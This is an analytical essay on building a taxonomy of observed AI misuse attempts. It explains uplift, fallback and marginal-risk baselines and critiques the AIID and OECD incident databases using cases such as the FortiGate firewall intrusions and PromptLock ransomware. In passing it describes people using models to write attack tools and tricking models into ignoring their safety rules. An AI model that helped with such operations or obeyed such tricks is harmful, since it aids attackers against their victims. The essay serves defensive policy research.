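# What a taxonomy of observed AI misuse attempts needs to distinguish

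## What counts as a misuse attempt, and what records of them are for

People misuse general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, to break into computers, commit fraud, spread propaganda and get help with dangerous research. AI companies, security firms, volunteers and governments keep records of these cases, which range from lengthy published investigations to database entries of a few lines. Companies and officials rely on these records to decide what a model should refuse, who may use it, what to defend and what the law should require people to report.

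Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network, in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post by the security staff of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the case. The intruders searched for management pages that administrators had left open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that they exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The intruders used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan their next steps. AWS rates their own skill as low to medium, and found that they mostly failed against systems that were patched or well defended and looked for easier targets instead.

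A network defender wants to know how the intruders got in and what kept them out, and AWS answers both questions. A company whose model they used wants to know whether a refusal would have ended the campaign, or whether the intruders would have carried on with the other service they were already using. AWS does not name the companies, and its findings do not settle this question. A regulator might ask whether AI caused the harm in the sense that a statute requires. A regulator might also ask how common such campaigns are, which a single case cannot show. In *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, the OECD concludes that AI lowers the barrier to large-scale cybercrime. That may well be right, but it is too general for either company to act on.

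### The terms

A *misuse attempt* is a person's or group's use of an AI model, or attempt to use one, for a harmful or forbidden purpose. It counts even if the model refuses, the plan fails or nobody is harmed. The person or group is called the *threat actor*, or actor. This definition depends on purpose, whereas an AI *incident* is an event that a database's editors list because they link an AI system to harm or near harm. A chatbot's bad medical advice to a well-meaning user may therefore be an incident, even though nobody attempted misuse. A request for malware that the model refuses is a misuse attempt, though it may never become an incident. The definition leaves the unit of counting open. The FortiGate case involves one actor, one campaign, at least two AI providers and more than 600 devices, so anyone adding it to other cases has to choose which of these to count.

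*Uplift* is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it. *Substitution* is AI doing work that the actor could already have done, hired or bought, so that cost changes more than ability. The FortiGate evidence points to both. AWS remarks that so many custom tools would typically indicate a well-resourced development team. Using AI to build them was substitution if the actor could have paid for such a team, and uplift if not. The actor could run standard hacking tools unaided but could not repair an attack that went wrong, so AI probably did some work the actor could have done more slowly and some the actor could not have done.

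*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes uplift both as a boost in capability and as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It then discusses speed, scale and depth. An attacker who works ten times faster but meets a well-defended network every time has gained capability without doing any more damage, so uplift here means only the gain in capability.

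*Sophistication* means the skill and resources an actor has without AI. Because of AI, how advanced an operation looks is a poor guide to the actor's sophistication, as the FortiGate case suggests. An investigator who had only the intruders' many custom tools might have guessed that a professional team was behind the operation. AWS could rate the actor low because the intruders left their plans and notes, including a log of failures, on a server that anyone could read.

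The remaining terms concern what would have happened without the model, or without AI at all. An actor's *fallback* is what the actor would use if denied a given model: another model, other software, hired people or nothing. AI in general, or a particular model, is *essential* if without it the operation would have failed or the actor would not have tried. *Counterfactual harm* is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm with the fallback.

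Substitution and fallback are easy to confuse because both involve replacing one thing with another. Substitution refers to the people and tools that AI replaces, while fallback refers to what an actor would use instead of a particular model if its provider cut off their access. An actor who depends heavily on AI may still depend very little on any one model.

### One attack, three numbers

Suppose an attack does 100 units of damage if it succeeds and none if it fails. The actor's chance of success depends on the means available to them, and the expected harm is that chance multiplied by 100.

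| Means available to the actor | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| This model | 0.30 | 30 |
| Best alternative model | 0.25 | 25 |
| No AI | 0.10 | 10 |

The expected harm of the attack is 30. AI in general contributes 30 − 10 = 20. This model contributes 30 − 25 = 5, which is also the counterfactual harm, since the actor would otherwise use the alternative model. Someone defending the target faces the whole 30. If only this provider cuts the actor off, that prevents 5. Preventing the full 20 would require keeping every useful model from the actor, and we would need evidence, not just this calculation, to know what actually happens when all providers refuse.

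Changing the figures shows how the two kinds of replacement differ. If the actor could hire a programmer and reach 0.28 without AI, the contribution of AI would drop to 2, and nearly everything the model does would be substitution. If instead the original actor had no rival model that was any better than working unaided, the fallback would be 0.10, and the contribution of this one model would rise to 20.

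Substitution can still increase harm, because the calculations above cover a single attempt. If an actor can afford one attack with a hired programmer but three with a cheap model, expected harm rises from 28 to 90, even though the chance of success per attack barely changes. The FortiGate campaign, which involved hundreds of weakly protected devices, looks more like an increase in the number of attacks than an increase in skill.

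The example also shows that an investigator can't tell from the logs of one successful attack whether it needed AI, or this model in particular. Out of 100 such attacks, 30 succeed. If any attack that would succeed with weaker means would also succeed with stronger ones, then 10 of the 30 would have succeeded with no AI, 15 needed AI but could have used either model, and 5 needed this model. AI was therefore essential in two thirds of the successes, and this model in one sixth.

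The 5 is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it is a small difference between two similar quantities. If each chance of success could be off by 0.05 either way, the contribution of AI could be anywhere from 10 to 30. The contribution of this model could be anywhere from −5 to 15, so the model may not have made things worse at all.

### The "but for" test of cause

A common test of cause, in law and in ordinary argument, is whether the harm would have happened without the act. This works well when there is only one possible cause, but it fails when several means would each have been enough, because each one looks harmless when the others would have caused the harm anyway.

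*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Accepting all five arguments would mean that no company caused the illness that killed the worker. Courts in some jurisdictions set the "but for" test aside in such cases and hold every company liable, even though precautions by any one of them would not have prevented the illness.

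The same thing happens with models. If two models each gave the actor a 0.30 chance, removing just one would change nothing, so each would contribute 0 while AI in general contributed 20. In the original example, the test assigns 5 units to the model the actor used and 0 to the alternative the actor didn't use, leaving 15 units of AI's contribution unassigned. The test is therefore a sound way to measure what one provider can achieve alone, but a bad way to judge who bears responsibility or what providers could achieve together.

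At least one company's policy applies a version of the essentialness test to individual models. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's February 2025 framework, under which a model reaches the "critical" threshold, and so receives the strictest treatment, only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Two equally dangerous models from different companies could each stay below that threshold because the catastrophe could occur with the other model.

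### Marginal risk, and marginal to what

Subtracting a baseline from a total has a name in AI policy, *marginal risk*. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built an assessment method around it. Their concern was open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. They wanted to know what such models add to the risk that society already runs from web search, older software and closed models. An assessment in their scheme takes six steps:

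1. Name the threat, the likely actors and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders can adapt to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In the example, steps 2 and 3 produce the 0.10, step 4 produces the gap above it, and step 5 covers how long the 0.30 will last once defenders respond. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Those six do not show on their own that open models raise the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues add that being incomplete does not make them wrong.

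Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions with this method for two kinds of misuse. They thought AI added little risk in automated hunting for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because open models let people with no expertise produce pictures of a chosen person, and the makers cannot recall a model once it is released. The cyber judgement dates from February 2024 and should be revisited as the evidence changes. Two years later, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks among the main developments of the past year.

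Later work also subtracts the risk that exists without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure that first estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and then adds AI. Old records of crimes without AI are therefore as useful as new records of crimes with it, because they provide baseline figures like 0.10. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates baseline from AI-enabled harm, and proposes comparing companies' limits on misuse by expected harm. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

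A marginal risk figure means little until its author states the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from a world that already contains the most risk-enabling models available, and reports that developers don't consistently specify which they use. In the example, the pre-AI baseline gives 20 and the post-AI baseline gives 5, and both are correct. But a post-AI baseline can hide growing risk, because it moves as new models are released. Suppose four companies in turn each release a model that raises the chance of success by 0.05, taking it from 0.10 to 0.30. Each can truthfully report a margin of 5 over the model before it, yet by the end expected harm has tripled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

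*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk as absolute numbers rather than percentages, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

Companies have acted on the post-AI version. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six whose safety policies referred, explicitly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies let each company relax its own safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent protection, though OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement. The reasoning is that actors would go to the rival anyway. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition fails for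 the FortiGate intruders, who used one service as their main planner and toolmaker and turned to another when they got stuck inside a particular network. For an actor like that, the second model is a supplement, so treating it purely as a fallback understates what each provider contributes.

### Where observed misuse fits among the evidence

Case records alone can't supply any of the three numbers, because a case has one outcome and each number depends on several. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a way to place the records beside other evidence by dividing the study of malicious use into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether a system can serve a given malicious purpose at all, which testers usually establish by playing the adversary before release. *Performance* is how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the job, compared with other tools and with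 people. *Observed use* is whether anyone uses the system that way in practice, and the evidence for it comes from providers' monitoring, journalists, outside investigators and incident databases.

A June 2023 paper shows why the stages need to be separated. In an exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and policymakers and the press took notice. The exercise established that this kind of misuse was plausible. But, as Goldstein and Sastry observe, nobody had tested whether the students would have done as well with a search engine, so AI's contribution was unmeasured. Follow-up studies that made the comparison had less clear-cut results.

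Figures like 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 should come from performance tests. Researchers can give one group the model, another group a rival model and a third only ordinary tools, and compare results. They cannot ethically give a new model to the people they worry about, such as a state propaganda team, so they test volunteers instead, whose skill, patience and aims may be quite different.

Records of observed use can fill that gap. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking at who uses a model, for what, and how often. For example, a developer might test whether terrorists could design a chemical weapon with its model, then learn from monitoring that they use it to plan timing and travel. Similarly, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but the users who mattered turned out to be criminals hiding evidence from the police.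 A record that corrects the list of things to test is useful even if it contains no estimate of uplift.

Records of misuse attempts are weak evidence of how often misuse occurs. Much misuse goes undetected, and if the undetected cases differ from the detected ones, collecting more detected cases can leave the picture as skewed as before. Publishers also choose which cases to report. Anthropic says it publishes the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that harms such as AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Last year's cases also involve last year's models, and an actor who found those models useless may try again with newer ones.

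### Four decisions that need different things

A record is good or bad evidence relative to a decision. Four decisions come up repeatedly when people cite records of misuse.

- *Safeguards.* A provider chooses what its model refuses, what its monitoring looks for and when to close an account. Acting alone, it can expect to prevent the 5. To choose well it needs to know at which step of an operation the model helped, and what the actor did after a refusal or a ban.
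- *Access and release.* A developer decides whom to trust with a capable model and whether to publish the weights. Sophistication matters here, since the same model may add a great deal for a novice and almost nothing for an expert. The relevant baseline also changes with the choice. If the 0.25 model in the example is free to download, no provider can push the actor's expected harm below 25 by closing accounts, and its release into a world with no other AI would have added 15.
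- *Defence priorities.* Whoever protects the target faces the 30, and it makes little difference to them how much of it is due to AI. A measure that halves the chance of success saves 15 units against an actor with this model and 12.5 against one with the alternative, more in both cases than the 5 that a ban by one provider prevents. For the FortiGate victims, AWS's advice was to close management pages to the internet and require a second proof of identity at login. What defenders need from a record is the way in, the point of failure and any change in speed or volume that their staff could not keep up with.
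- *Legal reporting.* Officials decide which events a company must report, and companies decide whether an event qualifies. A duty that depends on harm done looks at what happened, 100 units or none, and has no use for an expected value. Whether AI's part in the harm is enough then depends on how the law words the causal link. A law that demands "but for" causation by one named model would let most of the successful attacks in the example go unreported, including the 15 in every 30 that needed AI but could have used either model.

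## Public incident databases and the categories they use

Anyone can search two large collections of AI harms. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both rely mainly on news reports and cover accidents, such as robotaxi crashes, as well as misuse. Human editors write AIID's entries, while language models select and write AIM's.

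### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a source to AIID, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor files it as a *report* and either attaches it to an existing *incident ID* or writes a new one. The incident ID is AIID's own summary of the event: a title, a date, a paragraph of about 500 characters, and tags for who built the AI system, who used it and who suffered harm. A later lawsuit over the same event counts as another report, not another incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the totals for March 2026 as 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. ID numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), though that isn't an exact total because editors merge duplicates.

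*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires an incident to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. The harm can be alleged, and the database's editors don't investigate whether a claim is true, which is why many of their titles contain "reportedly".

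Editors judge AI's causal role by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. This is the "but for" test again, applied to AI in general rather than to one company's model, and it is the closest either database has to a test of whether AI was essential. But editors use it only to decide which incidents to include. They don't record how clearly an incident passed, so a scam that AI made slightly more convincing looks the same in the database as one that nobody could have run without AI. The test is also hard to apply from a news story. In the earlier example, 10 of every 30 successful attacks would have succeeded without AI. A strict editor should exclude those 10 but can't tell which they are.

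AIID's rule on near harm depends on what prevented the harm. If a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, AIID can list the case because someone outside the AI system prevented the loss. AIID usually leaves out a case where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot refuses to write malware. AIID therefore mostly records misuse that safeguards missed or that happened where there were none, so a company that wants to know what its refusals prevent won't find the successful ones there.

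Editors also decide where one incident stops and the next begins. They can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if the same people ran it with the same tools and aims, but they can also give an event within it a separate ID if, for example, its victim and date are independently documented. This helps people look up cases, but it makes the entries very unequal in scale. Incident 1486, a network of investment scams that used 15,500 web domains, counts the same as Incident 1566, in which one person in the Indian city of Indore lost about $2,000 to a caller using a relative's cloned voice.

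The "deployer" tag is for whoever used the AI system, so it covers employers, police forces, scammers and hackers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had trouble with this in *Whose Risks Count?* when they tried to link incidents to companies. In one case, AIID lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues identified the responsible companies from the underlying articles instead. Someone looking for threat actors would have to do similar work to separate them from the other deployers. When editors don't know an actor's name, they often enter a class such as "scammers", which gives the actor's role but not their skill.

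### How the OECD's monitor sorts the news

AIM classifies events as incidents or hazards. An *incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The harms that count are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of certain legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

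OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor classifies news events. A news service called Event Registry collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event that GPT-4o first labels an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

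A third model, o3-mini, reads up to three articles from different outlets and writes the title, the summary and tags such as the type of harm. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any describes the same event.

New articles can be added to an event for four days. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. This limit suits a car crash better than a hacking campaign, because investigators may need weeks to work out who was behind an attack and what AI did in it. By then, the entry's summary has already been written. The most informative article about a case of misuse may therefore start a second entry or never be added to the first.

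The monitor grows much faster than AIID. It held about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 in early December, which works out at roughly 24 new entries a day. (The OECD's methodology page gives two other figures, around 10 and an average of 30.)

Many entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describe no harm. Of the first 17 listed in early December, six were hazards. One was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. Another was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. In September, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, the monitor logged two hazards on the same day, apparently from the same news.

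Allmendinger and colleagues took AIM's records as of 8 September, checked each for actual harm and a contribution from AI, and merged duplicates, including any event that AIID or a third database, AIAAIC, already covered. This left 6,129 incidents that only AIM had, about a third of the number the monitor displayed a week later. The monitor's total is correctly quoted as "over 19,000 AI incidents and hazards", but the number of harmful events is far smaller, and the number of misuse attempts is smaller still.

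### Labels for harm, cause and intent

Researchers have added their own classifications to AIID. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, built one around harm. An AI harm in this scheme has four elements: an entity that suffered the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, so that analysts can count the two separately.

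Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), classifies the causes of incidents. For each incident, an annotator records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that produced the bad result, and marks each answer as "known" or "potential". This works well for a face recognition system that misidentifies a suspect, but badly for most misuse. In a voice-cloning scam, for example, the goal is to imitate a voice and the method is a neural network, but there is no fault to record because the system worked as its makers intended.

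*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of AIID's taxonomies to every entry. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only the core metadata, such as title, date, deployer and harmed party. The optional fields, which include attacker intent, are filled in inconsistently. Filtering AIID by an optional field therefore returns only the cases where an annotator filled it in, and these may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured.

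The MIT AI Incident Tracker avoids this problem by using a language model to annotate incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker classifies 1,600 AIID incidents. The model reads the reports attached to each incident and records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether the harm occurred before or after the system's release. It also assigns one of seven risk areas, rates the severity of several kinds of harm, and lists possible causes.

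The model tagged about half of all incidents as intentional. The largest risk area is "malicious actors", where the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the vast majority of cases involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos.

The "intentional" tag covers more than misuse, so this does not mean that half of AI incidents are misuse. The AI Incident Database defines an intentional risk as one that occurs as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and gives the example of an AI system that someone has deliberately programmed to show bias. A company that knowingly deploys a harmful product could therefore get the same tag as a fraudster using a chatbot.

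According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents labeled intentional has been rising, and incidents involving video, voice or image generators have increased sharply since 2022, to around half of the total. These tools make deception easier, which probably explains part of the rise. Changes in what reporters cover could also explain some of it, and the labels don't show how much each cause contributed.

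The MIT team judges that its model's labels match expert consensus about as closely as two human experts' labels match each other, but it still calls the patterns only indicative. A more basic limit is that the model works from the same reports as everyone else, so a better classifier can't supply details that journalists didn't ask about, such as how skilled a scammer was.

### Taxonomies built from press reports

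Some researchers have based their categories on actual cases of misuse. The best-known attempt is *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They collected about 200 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and coded each by what the actor did with the AI system and why.

"Generative AI Misuse: A Taxonomy of Tactics and Insights from Real-World Data" divides tactics into two families. In the first, the actor uses the system's capabilities, for example to impersonate a real person, invent fake personas, make sexual images of someone without consent or forge evidence. In the second, the actor attacks the system itself, for example by tricking it into ignoring its safety rules or by extracting private data from it. About nine in ten cases belonged to the first family, and the most common tactics in it involved faking a person's likeness or evidence.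 Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at a little over a quarter of cases, followed by making money and then fraud.

Marchal and colleagues concluded that most of the misuse involved widely available tools and required hardly any technical expertise. This was a useful correction in 2024, when much of the discussion was about exotic attacks on models. It suggested that companies should worry at least as much about people misusing ordinary features that work as intended as about those attacks.

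The finding is less informative about the four questions than it first appears. Skilled people can also use tactics that need little skill. A professional propaganda team can use a simple image generator, and coding the tactic won't reveal the team. The finding also doesn't settle whether AI added ability, because the taxonomy puts two kinds of case in the same category. Forged documents and fake personas are much older than AI, so in some cases AI may have replaced a photo editor or a hired writer. In others, a person with no such skills and no money to hire anyone may have made a convincing fake for the first time.

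The study also stops in March 2024, before AI agents were doing much real hacking. In one AIM entry from early December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA responded to multiple attacks on federal agencies and critical infrastructure by hackers using AI agent frameworks. The nine-in-ten figure should be cited as a description of press reporting in 2023 and early 2024.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, CSET, 2025) uses AIID cases to distinguish six ways AI causes harm. The three intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of AI, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harms that arise from how an organisation integrates a system into its work. These categories would make the MIT tracker's "intentional" tag more precise by separating companies that build harmful products from people who misuse harmless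 ones. A model provider can use this distinction when choosing a response, because closing accounts addresses misuse but not harmful design.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) coded 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, recording what went wrong, what harm followed and who suffered it. Most incidents came from how people used the system, and most harmed someone other than the user. Li and colleagues argue for giving more weight to non-technical measures such as public education and disclosure.

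This fits what Marchal and colleagues found, and I expect the general picture to hold for incidents that reach the news. But both studies depend on what became public, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. If reporters notice fake videos and overlook AI-written malware, both studies will undercount the malware.

### A breach of Canadian government networks

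An AIM entry dated 1 December 2026 describes an attack on Canadian government networks. According to the summary, "malicious actors" used "AI-assisted tools" to get in. The breach affected 4,600 people and organisations, compromised 125,000 documents and reached the country's export control system. The government temporarily shut down some public services. The entry's tags put the case under government and digital security, list the government and the general public as affected, and give the type of harm as "public interest".

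| Question | What the entry offers |
|---|---|
| Did AI add ability or replace other means? | The words "AI-assisted tools", with no account of what the tools did |
| How skilled was the actor? | The words "malicious actors" |
| Was the model essential? | No model named; a statement that the use of AI "directly leads to these harms" |
| How much harm would have happened anyway? | The harm that did happen, with nothing to compare it with |

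Only the last two rows contain anything resembling evidence. The statement about direct harm comes from the language model's explanation of why it chose the label "incident". The OECD's definition requires a causal link, and the model's explanation included one based on news articles. The model could have written the same sentence whether the intruder used AI to tidy up a phishing email or had an AI agent run the entire attack. The figures for people and documents are useful to Canadian officials and to anyone defending a similar network. They correspond to the 100 units of damage from one successful attack in the earlier example, but the equivalents of the 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 remain unknown.

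The same breach seems to appear in a second AIM incident from that day, filed under the United Kingdom. That entry combines AI-powered attacks on Canadian government services with a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network. The model's explanation labels the test "realized harm", but AIID's editors would normally exclude a demonstration like this because nobody suffered harm and no real target was at risk.

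A typical AIID entry can provide more facts. The title of Incident 1534 alone records Google's allegation that an operation called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini, Google's AI model, to create phishing sites for text-message scams. That gives a safeguards team at Google an actor, a model and a task, which is enough to start looking for similar accounts. It does not show whether ready-made phishing templates or a rival model would have worked as well. AIID has no field for the actor's skill, the available alternatives or what happened after the company stepped in, although an editor can attach the company's response if a source describes it.

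A database editor could add a field for which part of an operation the AI performed, and could often fill it in from the article. For hacking cases, MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques, already provides terms for this. Counterfactual harm is harder to record because no reporter or editor observes what the attackers would have done without AI. A field for it would hold an estimate, and the entry would need to include the reasoning behind it.

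### Why the counts are not rates

Reports of AI incidents in AIID rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 that year's total had already passed the total for all of 2024, as Booth (2026) reported in *TIME*. It is natural to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why the conclusion doesn't follow. A count mixes together how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. Roughly,

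entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose people use a system a million times in one year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and an incident database records 10% of those harms, for 100 entries. The next year, use doubles, the harm rate halves, and growing press interest raises the share recorded to 15%. The database gains 150 entries, 50% more than the year before, even though each use was half as likely to cause harm.

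Interpreting a count of misuse incidents requires knowing roughly how many attempts were made at that kind of misuse, rather than how many times the chatbot was used, and only the provider can estimate that. A rise in recorded scams could mean more scammers, more attempts by the same scammers, or more effective scams.

Incident totals also depend on whether one counts database entries or the cases they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few entries summarised claims about large numbers of users. The increase is sixfold by entries and at least five-thousandfold by cases, but neither figure measures a change in risk.

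AIID's coverage also depends on which harms become news. Atherton and McGregor expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to miss harms inside private organisations. Companies seldom make up for this by reporting incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that those providing or deploying the AI reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

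I think databases of misuse incidents are also biased towards cases where the use of AI is visible in the result. A fake video of a prime minister selling cryptocurrency is news partly because viewers can see that something is wrong with it. A well-written fraudulent email looks like any other email, and the victim may never learn that a model wrote it. The prominence of deepfakes in the MIT tracker could therefore mean that they are the most common form of misuse, or only that they are the easiest to recognise.

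Editors' choices about where to search can also change the counts. AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, and Atherton grouped 25 of them under political and civic influence operations. By my count, 14 of those 25 concern Kosovo. The share is this high because Atherton noticed reports about manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then worked backwards through the local press for earlier cases that foreign outlets had ignored. Deepfakes in Kosovo had not suddenly outnumbered those in the rest of the world. The search added real events that had been missing from the database, but it also made any chart of influence operations by country or quarter less accurate.

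One response is to look at trends instead of totals. If a database always captures the same fraction of harms, its growth rate will be right even though its totals are too low. Mengesha and colleagues build on this idea, estimate use and harm separately, and give no estimate when the data are too thin. This clearly improves on raw counts, but it depends on the biases staying fairly stable. A targeted search like the one in Kosovo breaks that condition, as does a change in press attention. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media coverage lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

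Counts do establish a minimum. If a database holds 27 well-documented AI scams from a given period, at least 27 took place. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases this way, to set a lower bound for their estimates of harm. A minimum is enough to refute the claim that a form of misuse never happens, but it doesn't help someone decide whether scams or hacking deserves the larger budget.

### What the databases are for

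The people who run the databases probably know about most of these limits. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat AIID as a census or present its counts as safety rates without a proper denominator. The OECD calls its entries a useful starting point and acknowledges that they are probably a subset of what happens. Because the databases were not designed to estimate uplift, it would be unfair to call them failures for not doing it.

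The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modelled on aviation safety. According to the database, deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry studies its accidents. AIID is intended to let AI developers look up past failures so they can avoid repeating them. For that purpose, an entry needs to describe what happened clearly enough for someone else to recognise the danger. It doesn't need to show that AI was essential or what the actor would have done without it.

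The analogy with aviation is weaker for misuse than for accidents. A scammer whose method stops working will try a new one or change models, whereas a faulty part doesn't adapt when engineers fix it. Aviation investigators can also examine the wreckage and require witnesses to cooperate, while AIID's editors usually have only a few articles to work from.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeat incidents, revealing new risks, evaluating safety measures and pricing insurance. Public databases are reasonably suited to the first two, because a single good description can be enough. Evaluating a safety measure requires knowing what happens without it, and pricing insurance requires knowing how many customers were exposed but suffered no loss, and news stories rarely include either.

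Two AIID entries show how incident databases can help the public. In January 2026, scammers sent a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, an AI-generated image of their missing puppy and asked for money to pay a vet. In April, a family in Deltona, also in Florida, received similar images of their missing dog. AIID's editors added both cases after April, too late to warn the second family. But anyone who reads the entries now, such as staff at an animal shelter or local police department, can tell owners to expect the scam and ask for proof before paying. The advice holds whether AI gave the scammers a new ability or only saved them time editing photos.

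## Reports of AI-made attacks that were wrong or could not be checked

Database editors usually have to trust a journalist or a company that says AI was involved in an attack. In 2025, two widely repeated claims about ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to release them, showed how that trust can be misplaced. One was about a program that used AI but had not been made by a criminal, and the other came with almost no evidence that the real criminals it described had used AI.

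### PromptLock

In late August 2025 the security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had found "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. Its researchers had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for scanning. PromptLock contained written instructions for a downloadable OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, and ran whatever code the model wrote in response, whereas ordinary ransomware already contains the code that does the damage. The model's code could search a victim's files, copy some of them out and encrypt them.

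The evidence that PromptLock used AI was very good, because any analyst with a copy of the file could read the instructions and see the calls to the model. But nobody had evidence of a crime. ESET acknowledged that it had not seen PromptLock in an attack, and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET still called the threat "very real" in its press release, and Tom's Hardware published *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered*, which included the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

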